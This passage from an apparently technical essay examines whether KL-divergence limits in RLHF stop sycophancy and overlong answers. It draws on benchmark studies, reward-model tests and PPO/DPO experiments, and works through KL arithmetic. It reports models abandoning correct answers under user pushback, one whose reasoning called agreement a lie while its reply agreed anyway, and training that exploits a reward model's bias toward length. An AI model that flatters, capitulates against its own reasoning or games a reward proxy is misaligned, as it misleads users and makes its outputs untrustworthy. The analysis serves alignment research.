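In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by electromagnetic sensing of metal, then agreed on the twelfth turn that they use weight sensors. In the reasoning it wrote before that reply, the model called agreement a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Among the models whose reasoning Tang and colleagues could read, the correct position still appeared there in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. Claude Sonnet 5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, although a human annotator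 agreed with 88 percent of a sample of its verdicts. The percentages come from conversations in which the user never gives up, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations end this way.

How a user applies pressure can matter as much as which assistant they use. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven commercial models about 760,000 times. Each replay contained a question, an answer and a line of pushback. A matching control omitted the pushback, since a model asked twice may change its answer anyway. On 240 short moral dilemmas, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently. A mild challenge that gave no opinion raised the rate by only 4.7 points. Claude Opus 5 did not move under either kind of pressure.

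The two kinds of pressure ranked the models in almost unrelated orders. Under a stated opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 moved 25.5 points and Sonnet 4.6 moved 2.9. Under a mild challenge, Sonnet 5 moved only 4.0 points and Sonnet 4.6 moved 15.2. A test based on challenges would therefore support Anthropic's report of improvement, but a test based on opinions would contradict it. The researchers did not treat the consensus labels on the moral dilemmas as the truth, so a changed verdict there is not necessarily an error. Arithmetic problems do have right answers, and on these Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. A single flip rate would count both as sycophancy.

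These measurements support the claim that flattery and capitulation persist in current products across companies and test designs, but they do not establish a single rate or a steady trend. The stability of Claude Opus 5's answers to the moral dilemmas is also evidence against the view that training on human preferences must produce an assistant that gives in to users.

### Answers that are too long

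*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, January 2026) provides the most direct evidence on length. It introduces YapBench, a test with 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. Sixty are empty or unclear messages, such as a lone emoji or "help", where the best reply is a brief request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with a single short answer, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that was still correct, clear and sufficient, and counted how many characters longer a model's answer was. They took the median for each category and averaged the three medians.

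They tested 76 models with no system prompt. The table gives the excess characters for eight of them.

| Model | Average | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 226 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
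| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave the shortest responses of all 76 models. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied with one word, while newer models added Jupiter's diameter and its mass relative to the other planets. When sent only the number 42, Gemini 3 Flash mentioned Douglas Adams, the atomic number of molybdenum and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

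Newer models tended to be slightly wordier. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21, so date accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. Borisov and colleagues suggest that reward models and automated judges that favour long answers contribute to the wordiness, but they did not test this. Their results show that developers have considerable room to limit length. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the assistants trained on human feedback in the 2023 survey, so such training does not inevitably produce long answers. GLM-4.7 averaged 66.3 excess characters, less than a twentieth of the figure for GLM-4.5 from the same developer.

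The benchmark doesn't cover prompts where detail is useful, so a model could score well by giving short answers to everything. The researchers plan to add prompts that call for long answers as a control.

### What the inference needs

Three premises must hold for flattering and long-winded assistants to be evidence that a KL budget is not enough. The developers must have trained the assistants under a KL limit, optimization against the judge must have caused the behaviour, and the harm to users must be more than a minor side effect.

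Premise (b) has mixed support. Sharma and colleagues followed Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and found that it gave biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on. It already did both when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages contributed too. When they used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-N on a different starting model, with N up to 32, that model repeated users' mistakes and deferred to their suggested answers less often. They argue that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy would have trained it out of Claude 2. This did not happen, so the reward model was at least a poor remedy. Whether it also caused the sycophancy is less clear. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that the evidence from pretrained models conflicts, and *From Preference Data to Personalization*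 (2026) reports that preference data reward agreement only in some contexts.

The GPT-4o episode is also ambiguous on this point. If the thumbs signal rewarded flattery, the update exploited an error in the reward. If the weakened primary signal merely stopped suppressing a habit from earlier training, as in the calculation above, the combined reward could still have discouraged flattery, but too weakly. OpenAI's description is compatible with either explanation or both.

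OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it, which settles premise (c) for the extreme case. Everyday cases are harder to judge. A needless paragraph under a line of code wastes a few seconds of a reader's time and some computing power, while agreement with a false belief about medicine could do lasting harm. The harm also depends on whether people want the agreement and detail they receive. A developer who holds the bounded-exploitation reading could accept every measurement above and still judge the remaining harm worth tolerating.

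### Whether the developers used a KL limit

The argument from products assumes premise (a), but few developers of released assistants have published their KL settings. Some figures exist for older models. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, gives a β of 0.02. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 gives 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the larger ones. Meta trained the models for 200 to 400 iterations and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

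Llama 2 is the clearest example for the argument that KL budgets are not enough. Its 70-billion-parameter chat model was trained with both a KL penalty and early stopping, yet its accuracy fell more than that of any other model in the 2023 survey when users suggested wrong answers. If the claim is that the limits developers have actually used are enough, this result counts against it, though the cause of the drop is in doubt.

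But the penalty in that run was very weak. Under the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by 2.7 at β = 1, but by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, at β = 0.02 and by e²⁰⁰ at β = 0.005. Unless the reward scores fall within a tiny range, a model that reached that solution would give the answers the judge scores highest almost exclusively. In practice, training stops long before then. The number of steps probably did more than the penalty to determine how far these models moved, which agrees with the finding by Gao and colleagues that a penalty acts much like stopping earlier. The result therefore also depends on the measure developers use to decide when to stop, and in the GPT-4o case the available measures did not reveal the problem.

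Olmo 3, a newer model, had no KL penalty in its last round of reinforcement learning. The *WildTrace* experiment with DPO used a β of 5, a thousand times the value for the largest Llama 2 models, but the comparison means little because β controls the divergence only loosely in DPO.

In the *SPINE* tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model gave in to 90 percent of the false assumptions within 25 turns, and was wrong on 37 percent from the start. The model saw only the ten most recent turns, so its figure is not directly comparable with those for the commercial models. Olmo's training recipe is open, but a KL penalty covered only part of the training, so the model's flattery cannot be attributed straightforwardly to a failure of that penalty.

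For the commercial assistants in the newer tests, premise (a) is mostly an assumption. OpenAI's two explanations of the GPT-4o update discuss reward signals, their relative weights and the tests before launch, but neither mentions KL divergence, a reference model or a rule for ending training. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 system card describes a new reward signal and does not mention a limit either. OpenAI may have used a limit and left it out as a routine detail in accounts written for the general public. The documents do show that OpenAI responded to flattery by changing the reward signals.

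Those who think KL budgets are enough can reply that penalties as weak as those in Llama 2 barely limited the model, and that a budget near the peak of gold reward would have contained the damage. But they are then no longer claiming that the usual settings are enough. Developers would also have to find the peak, which they cannot do with a measure of quality that rises with flattery. Critics, however, cannot cite the GPT-4o update as a KL limit that failed, because it is not known whether OpenAI had set one.

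## How much sycophancy and length a small KL budget allows

Few companies publish their KL settings, but arithmetic can settle part of the question. A KL limit restricts how much training can change the model. If making a frank assistant flattering took a lot of KL, a flattering assistant would be a sign that its developers had set the limit too loosely or applied it to the wrong stage of training. If it takes very little, an assistant can become much more flattering within a budget that most developers would call tight, so its flattery is weak evidence about the budget.

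### The least KL that agreement costs

Take the prompts in which a user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that do not. Let p be the share of agreeing answers under the reference model and p′ the share after training. Whatever else training changes, the KL divergence on these prompts is at least

p′ · log(p′/p) + (1 − p′) · log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

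This follows from the data-processing inequality. Recording only whether an answer agrees discards information, and discarding information cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions. A model reaches this minimum if it raises the probability of every agreeing answer by one common factor and lowers that of every other answer by another, keeping the proportions within each group unchanged.

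| Agreeing answers, reference model | Cost of reaching 50% (nats) | Cost of reaching 90% | Cost of reaching 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.79 | 1.20 |

A model that agreed in one answer out of ten can agree in half of them with a KL of 0.51 nats, and in nine out of ten with 1.76 nats. The last column gives log(1/p), and a KL budget above that value does not limit how often the model agrees.

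These KL divergences are small compared with those in published experiments. The KL-penalized summarizer that Xu and colleagues trained ended at 9.2, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-N runs went up to about 10 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during a run to hold the KL near a target, so a KL budget also describes training realistically.

The KL divergence also increases only on the prompts where the behaviour changes. If one prompt in twenty contains a false belief, and the model goes from agreeing with 10 percent of these beliefs to agreeing with 90 percent, the divergence averaged over all prompts rises by 0.09 nats. A developer who monitors the average would probably not notice the change.

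### What longer answers cost

Length varies continuously, so the calculation needs an assumption about how it varies. Suppose that the logarithm of the reference model's answer length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of its answers are then between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical length. Moving the whole distribution so that the typical answer becomes k times as long costs

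(log k)² / (2 · 0.5²).

Making answers 25 percent longer requires a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, making them 50 percent longer requires 0.33, and doubling their length requires 0.96. No change with a smaller KL divergence raises the average log-length by as much. Halving the length would also require 0.96 nats.

The KL needed to double answer length depends heavily on the assumed spread. If log length has a standard deviation of 1, doubling takes only 0.24 nats, because the reference model already gives many answers of twice the typical length. The same budget therefore gives a developer less protection when the SFT model's answers vary more in length.

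If agreement and length vary independently, the minimum KL divergence needed to increase both is the sum of the minimums for each. Raising agreement from 10 to 50 percent while doubling the length of answers then takes at least 1.47 nats. If agreeing answers also tend to be longer, the total can be lower, because increasing one also increases the other.

### Best-of-16 as a yardstick

Nats are hard to picture, and best-of-N gives them a more familiar meaning. Rank the reference model's possible answers to a prompt by score, and give each a position u between 0 for the worst and 1 for the best. The top answer out of N draws lands at position u with density N·u^(N−1), where a single draw would have density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. Since log u averages −1/N for the top answer, the result is

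log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 16 this gives 1.84 nats, slightly more than the minimum KL needed to move agreement from 10 to 90 percent. Keeping the best of 16 answers is a modest amount of selection. If a judge ranked answers by length alone, best-of-16 would return answers about 2.4 times the typical length, given the spread assumed above.

The derivation assumes that no two draws tie. When ties are possible, the formula can overstate the divergence. Beirami and colleagues give an example in which the model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. Best-of-N soon returns the preferred output nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula as an upper bound by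 a different route.

The same thing happens with agreement. If a judge scores every agreeing answer above every other answer and makes no finer distinctions, best-of-16 raises agreement from 10 percent to 81 percent, with an actual KL divergence of 1.42 nats. If the judge also ranks the answers within each group, the KL divergence rises towards 1.84 nats while the rate of agreement stays the same. The extra 0.42 nats comes from selecting among agreeing answers and among corrections.

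### The general guarantee

Pinsker's inequality is the standard guarantee that covers every behaviour, including ones nobody has thought to measure. If the KL divergence is K nats, the probability of any set of answers can change by at most √(K/2). That is 10 percentage points for 0.02 nats and 50 for half a nat.

At 2 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a behaviour's share to 100 points, which rules nothing out. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, calls the inequality "totally and utterly useless" above 2 nats. He recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−K)), which always stays below 100 points. At 2 nats this bound allows a change of 93 points. That does not limit the rise of a behaviour that starts at 10 percent, because its share can rise by at most 90 points, which the bound already allows at 1.66 nats.

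Both inequalities are looser than the two-outcome formula because they must hold for any starting share. Canonne proves Pinsker's inequality by reducing it to the two-outcome case. A developer who knows the reference model's rate of agreement, p, can use the exact formula, but it no longer limits agreement once the KL budget reaches log(1/p).

The formula does protect against behaviour that the reference model almost never shows. Raising the probability of an answer from one in a million to nine in ten would take 12.1 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as the appeal of KL over other measures of distance, since very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the base model remain very unlikely. But the protection is limited, because raising the same answer's probability to one in a hundred takes only 0.08 nats. If the judge overrates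 that answer by 1,000 points, this raises the average overrating by 10 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that KL regularization does not mitigate errors with such heavy tails.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a KL limit keeps the assistant close to the reference model, which does not guarantee that it stays close to the people whose answers that model learned to imitate, and those people are what developers care about. Suppose they never confirmed a false belief, but the reference model does so 30 percent of the time because it imitates them imperfectly. If the assistant also does so 30 percent of the time, this adds nothing to its KL divergence from the reference model, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

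Their main theorem extends this to unfamiliar situations. An ideal predictor cannot rule out behaviour that it has no evidence about, especially behaviour with a short description, so a model trained for reward can adopt such behaviour with little KL divergence from the predictor. When they fine-tuned a model against Mixtral, an openly released language model, they found that it did exploit this weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. The theorem concerns agents much more capable than present assistants. Flattery is a simpler case, because SFT models already flatter often enough that it uses little of the KL budget.

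### When training makes agreement more common

The minimum KL needed for a behavior shows what a model could do within a budget, but whether the model becomes more agreeable depends on the judge. Shapira and colleagues derive the conditions for this from the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, which multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of e raised to their score difference divided by β, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image-generating models, states as a proposition. Many different answers can be flattering, so Shapira and colleagues' theorem has to compare groups of answers.

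Let g be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other. The average of g over a model's answers is its rate of agreement. Written with β as the price of KL, the theorem says that training changes this rate by exactly

Cov(g, e^(r/β)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the same answers. The proof takes two lines. The new rate is the average of g·e^(r/β) divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate and putting both over Z leaves the definition of a covariance. So training increases agreement whenever agreeing answers receive larger weights than average, and reduces it whenever they receive smaller ones.

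Because g takes only two values, the covariance splits into parts that are easier to interpret:

change in rate = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average weight e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and m₀ the average weight among the rest. The factor p(1 − p) makes the effect nearly vanish when the reference model is already confident. Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, which is a more convenient form for calculation.

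Suppose that a judge scores every agreeing answer 0.2 points above every correction, that the reference model agrees 10 percent of the time, and that the KL coefficient β is 0.1. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, from 0.11 to 0.82. The optimized model agrees 45 percent of the time, with a KL of 0.41 nats. With the same judge, it agrees 12 percent of the time at β = 1, with a KL of 0.002 nats, and 86 percent of the time at β = 0.05, with a KL of 1.58 nats.

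Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 points means that annotators choose the agreeing answer over the correction 55 percent of the time. A developer could look through a few hundred comparisons without noticing this preference. Similarly, with the spread assumed earlier, a judge that awards an extra 0.19 points for each doubling of length is enough to double the length of the typical answer at β = 0.1.

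When β is large compared with the differences between scores, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change in the rate simplifies to roughly

p(1 − p) · Δ / β,

where Δ is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of the others. Shapira and colleagues prove that if this covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average over a set of prompts, then agreement rises at every sufficiently tight limit. Doubling β roughly halves the increase, but no finite β removes it. For the strong form of the claim that a KL budget is enough, this is an awkward result, because the smallest budgets are exactly where the sign of the judge's bias decides the outcome.

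They also trace the gap to the annotators. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the judge learns them perfectly, the gap equals the average log-odds of people preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one. This average can be negative even when annotators choose agreement in most comparisons, because a few agreeing answers may lose heavily enough to outweigh the rest.

### When a looser limit reverses the effect

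At smaller values of β, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreement scores higher on average but strong optimization makes it less common. The reverse, in which correction scores higher on average but strong optimization makes agreement more common, is more worrying for developers. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 3, perhaps because it is unusually warm and well written. Agreeing answers then average 0.3, so correction scores higher on average.

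If the reference model agrees 30 percent of the time, training at β = 2 lowers the rate to 26 percent, with a KL divergence of 0.06 nats. Training at β = 0.5 raises the rate to 71 percent, with a divergence of 1.9 nats, because it shifts the model toward the one kind of agreeing answer that the judge scores very highly. The tight limit works here as its supporters hope, because it keeps the assistant in the range where the judge's average preference against agreement holds. A developer who tested the judge only on typical answers would conclude that it discouraged sycophancy, which is true at β = 2 but not at β = 0.5.

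### Tests on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using three public models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. They took the question sets from Sharma and colleagues, in which the user either tentatively suggests an answer (for example, that unused muscle turns into fat) or challenges one that the assistant has already given.

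For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to put accuracy first. Three judges then scored all the answers. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. This proportion was similar across the judges, regardless of size, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

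The two instructions may have produced answers that differ in tone and length as well as in agreement, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. A judge that scores an encouraging style higher could show a gap even if it does not reward agreement itself. This matters less for predicting the effect of training, which would reinforce the encouraging answers in any case, but it does matter to a developer deciding what to correct. Counting prompts by the sign of the gap also treats small and large gaps alike.

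They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement and ran best-of-N with a different starting model, so that the answers being selected were not the ones used to measure the gap. As N grew, the rate of sycophantic answers rose where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. Best-of-N depends only on how the judge ranks answers, but its theorem has the same form, with a power of each answer's rank in place of e^(r/β).

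They also compared one public model trained with PPO to the SFT model it came from, and the PPO model was more sycophantic. The judges favoured correction on most prompts, so the count of gaps alone would not have predicted this. The increase may come from the prompts where the gap was large or the SFT model was undecided. It could also come from a difference between the judge used in that training run and the three in the study, and the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

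### What the rest of the judge's preferences absorb

The low-KL changes worked out above fit Gao and colleagues' warning about "extremely small but well targeted perturbations". In the same passage, they note that a model can also change in ways that use up KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward. That may be one reason reinforcement learning used so much more KL than best-of-N in their runs.

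The minimum KL values above are therefore a worst case. Training optimizes the judge's whole score rather than agreement itself, so most of the KL goes to whatever else the score depends on. Suppose the gap is still 0.2 points, but scores within each group also vary for reasons unrelated to agreement, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The odds of agreement still rise by a factor of e^(0.2/β), because the extra variation multiplies m₁ and m₀ by the same factor. But the model also moves towards the higher-scoring answers in both groups, which adds s²/(2β²) nats to the KL.

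The table shows how often a model that started at 10 percent agrees once it has used a given budget.

| KL budget (nats) | All spent on agreement | Other variation as large as the gap (s = 0.2) | Other variation five times the gap (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 45% | 21% | 12% |
| 2 | 95% | 41% | 14% |
| 8 | 100% | 81% | 20% |

In the last column, agreement only doubles even at 8 nats, well past the point where the general guarantee stops ruling anything out. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim that a KL budget is enough. When a judge's bias is small compared with everything else it rewards, the side effect stays modest, and its growth slows as the budget increases, much like the s√(2K) cap on exploitation. In the middle column, the same budgets and the same 0.2-point gap produce a thoroughly sycophantic assistant because the judge is different.

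The last column also depends on there being other ways to improve an answer. When a user asks for feedback on a short poem, for example, answers may differ mainly in how much they praise it, and praise could then account for most of the variation in score.

A developer who sets a KL budget can be confident that the assistant will not routinely do things the SFT model practically never did, and can calculate the highest rate of agreement the budget permits. For a habit the SFT model already has, that limit is usually too high to be useful. Within the limit, the assistant will agree more often than the SFT model if the judge favors agreement, and less often if the judge disfavors it. The size of the change depends on how strong that preference is compared with the judge's other preferences.

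A tight KL limit does harm when the reward favours correction over agreement. If correction scores 0.2 points higher, training at β = 0.1 would lower agreement from 10 percent to 1.5 percent with a KL of only 0.06 nats, while at β = 1 agreement would stay above 8 percent. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a similar effect in reinforcement learning against an automatic checker that some wrong answers can fool. In one setting, training without a KL penalty made such answers rarer. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent. The penalty held the model to the base model's mix of right and wrong answers, which helps only if training would have produced a worse mix. According to measurements by Shapira and colleagues, a judge would have made the assistant less sycophantic on more than half of the prompts they tried, and on those prompts a tighter limit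 preserves more of the SFT model's flattery.

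## Whether a tighter KL budget stops answers from getting longer

Length is the easiest behaviour to use for checking these calculations against real training runs, because researchers can vary β and count tokens exactly. Measuring flattery requires someone to decide what counts as flattery. If a tight KL budget is enough, it should keep answers near the SFT model's length and still let the model improve in other ways.

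### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD contains pairs of conversational replies written by a language model, with prompts that made one reply better than the other. With β at 0.04, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

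"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the rise in reward came from length by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the SFT model with the trained model inside each bin. If training had improved answers of every length, the gain within bins would have been about as large as the overall gain. It was only 2 percent of the overall gain on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The rest came from moving answers into longer bins, which the reward model scored higher. The Stack figure may understate the role of length, because the SFT model's answers there were already close to the maximum length allowed.

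Singhal and colleagues then tripled β to 0.12. Training did not converge at higher values. The overall rise in reward shrank from 0.82 to 0.20 points on WebGPT and from 0.94 to 0.61 on RLCD. The share of that rise that did not depend on length increased from 2 to 15 percent on WebGPT and from 53 to 57 percent on Stack, but fell from 27 to 19 percent on RLCD. The tighter limit therefore reduced the total gain without reliably increasing the share that did not depend on length. Even on WebGPT, where that share increased most, the gain within length bins rose only from 0.02 to 0.03 points.

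They also tried other ways of limiting answer length during PPO. The table gives the average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against standard PPO, as judged by a panel of language models. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO, β = 0.04 | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
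| PPO, β = 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| PPO with scaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| PPO without updates on long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| PPO with a length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |

On WebGPT, the higher β removed most of the extra length but lowered the win rate by five points. Scaling the rewards (subtracting their running average and dividing by their running spread) removed nearly as much length and lowered the win rate by one point, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. Scaling is not fully separate from a KL limit, because dividing every reward by the same number changes the effective β.

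On the other two datasets, the higher β hardly changed length, but the win rate fell by five and seven points. The length cap may explain why answers stayed long on Stack, but not on RLCD, where they averaged 97 tokens. On RLCD, the tighter KL budget reduced the improvement in win rate without removing any of the extra length.

On Stack, one change to the reward model worked better than any of these changes. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the training pairs so that, for any given difference in length, the longer answer won no more often than the shorter one. PPO against the resulting reward model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's, and won 57 percent of comparisons against standard PPO. Rebalancing failed on WebGPT, where it left the reward model barely better than guessing, and on RLCD, where the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to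 0.62.

PPO does not lengthen answers by itself. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, longer answers scored lower (a correlation of about −0.3), since a refusal is short and usually harmless. PPO against that model did not make answers longer, though they eventually became strange in other ways.

### A judge that only counts tokens

An experiment with a deliberately bad judge gives KL limits their strongest support on this question. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

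score = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They ran PPO on this score with the usual KL penalty and again with β at zero. For comparison, they also drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The win rates in the next table are against the SFT model, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
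|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length score and a KL penalty | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| PPO with the length score and no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

With the KL penalty, training on length alone did about as well as training on human or synthetic preferences. On RLCD, removing the penalty made answers two thirds longer and eliminated nearly all of the gain. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out repetitive padding, which the SFT model would rarely write, so answers can get longer only by becoming more descriptive.

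A supporter of the strong form could take this as a demonstration, because a KL penalty made a useful training signal out of a judge that could hardly be easier to exploit. But the same numbers imply that the learned reward models were almost no better than a token count, at least as far as this panel could tell. For a developer who wants training to make answers more accurate, the experiment shows that the KL penalty preserved the SFT model's competence and the reward model failed to add to it.

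Length alone did not determine the panel's choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while answers from PPO with the length score averaged 118 tokens and won 56 percent of the time.

### Sweeps over β

The Singhal experiments compare two penalties. *ODIN* (2024), by researchers at Nvidia and the University of Maryland, varies β together with the other settings of reinforcement learning. It compares each trained model with the SFT model using a win score,

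50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons,

and plots this score against average length. A setting is better only if it scores higher at the same length, which reduces the advantage that long answers have with automated evaluators. A larger β did prevent excessive growth in length, but it also held the model closer to the SFT model, and the win score fell.

β made little difference once the researchers also clipped the rewards, treating every score above a fixed ceiling as equal to the ceiling. An answer that has reached the ceiling gets no more reward for being longer, so clipping removes some of the incentive that β would otherwise have to offset. However, clipping needed careful tuning, and a ceiling that was too low stopped the model from learning. A tighter restriction on each PPO update raised the best scores by about 2.5 points at a given length. The researchers found no simple rule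 for choosing all these settings together.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) found the same link between β and length without a separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's data for helpful and harmless dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 against 75.7 tokens for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet DPO produced answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of lengths in the data. Answers were longer at smaller values of β, among the three tested (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05).

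They then added a length penalty to the DPO loss. Models trained with this penalty under looser KL limits had a higher KL divergence, but their answers were as short as the β = 0.5 model's. GPT-4 also preferred their answers more often, by close to 20 percent on dialogue and 15 percent on summaries. The tight limit had therefore kept answers short, but it had also prevented improvements unrelated to length.

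Early stopping did not prevent longer answers either in their dialogue experiment at β = 0.1. The ordinary DPO model's win rate peaked within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its length and KL divergence kept rising afterwards. Even the best available stopping rule, which was to stop at that peak, would therefore have left the developer with a model that wrote far more than the SFT model. The length-penalized model improved steadily for two passes and finished with a higher win rate, about half the length and less than 40 percent of the KL divergence.

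Answer length does not always double. Park and colleagues also trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on comparisons that a GPT model had labelled. At the same β of 0.1, DPO lengthened answers by 9 percent, from 252 to 276 tokens, and raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 5.92 to 6.48. Adding the length penalty barely changed either number. The bounded-exploitation reading fits this case well, because the extra length was small and training clearly helped.

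Rafailov and colleagues ran DPO at seven KL budgets on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with ones from the dataset. Models with wide budgets performed best after training on a quarter of the data. The win rate rose and then fell as KL grew, and the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described this pattern.

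Adding the length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not remove the decline, and Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty might even make it worse. So length was one of several weaknesses that training exploited. The penalized model also won less often than the ordinary one at low KL. This may partly reflect GPT-4's bias toward longer text, which gives an ordinary DPO model an early advantage.

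### Why length and KL are entangled

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model is a sum with one term per token:

log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) = Σₜ log( π(yₜ | earlier tokens) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier tokens) )

The KL divergence is the average of this sum over the trained model's answers. The expected value of each term is itself a KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, so it cannot be negative. If a model has drifted by 0.02 nats per token, a 100-token answer accumulates 2 nats and a 230-token answer accumulates 4.6 nats.

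A KL penalty can therefore discourage length without measuring it. At that invented rate of drift, the 130 tokens that standard PPO added on WebGPT would incur a penalty of 0.10 reward points at β = 0.04 and 0.31 at β = 0.12, compared with a total gain of 0.82. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective has no such length penalty, since it depends only on the whole answer's score. The length penalty arises because real training also changes a model's wording in ways that earn no reward, and longer answers contain more of those changes.

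A second effect works in the opposite direction. To write more, a model has to change only a few of its decisions, namely whether to stop at the end of a sentence. Suppose the SFT model stops with probability 0.2 after each sentence, which gives five sentences on average. Lowering that probability to 0.1 doubles the average to ten. Each decision then costs

0.1 · log(0.1/0.2) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.8) ≈ 0.037 nats,

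and an average of ten decisions per answer brings the total to 0.37 nats. Better content usually requires different words in many places. At 0.02 nats per token, a 200-token answer with slightly different wording throughout costs 4 nats, over ten times as much. When a judge rewards both, a small budget goes furthest on length.

Length is also easy for a reward model to learn. On the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the longer answer had won only 56, 60 and 63 percent of the comparisons. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. They also tracked the reward model's predictions over several passes through the training pairs, and it stayed close to undecided about most of them. The pairs it confidently got right were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and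 the pairs it confidently got wrong were mostly ones where the shorter answer had won.

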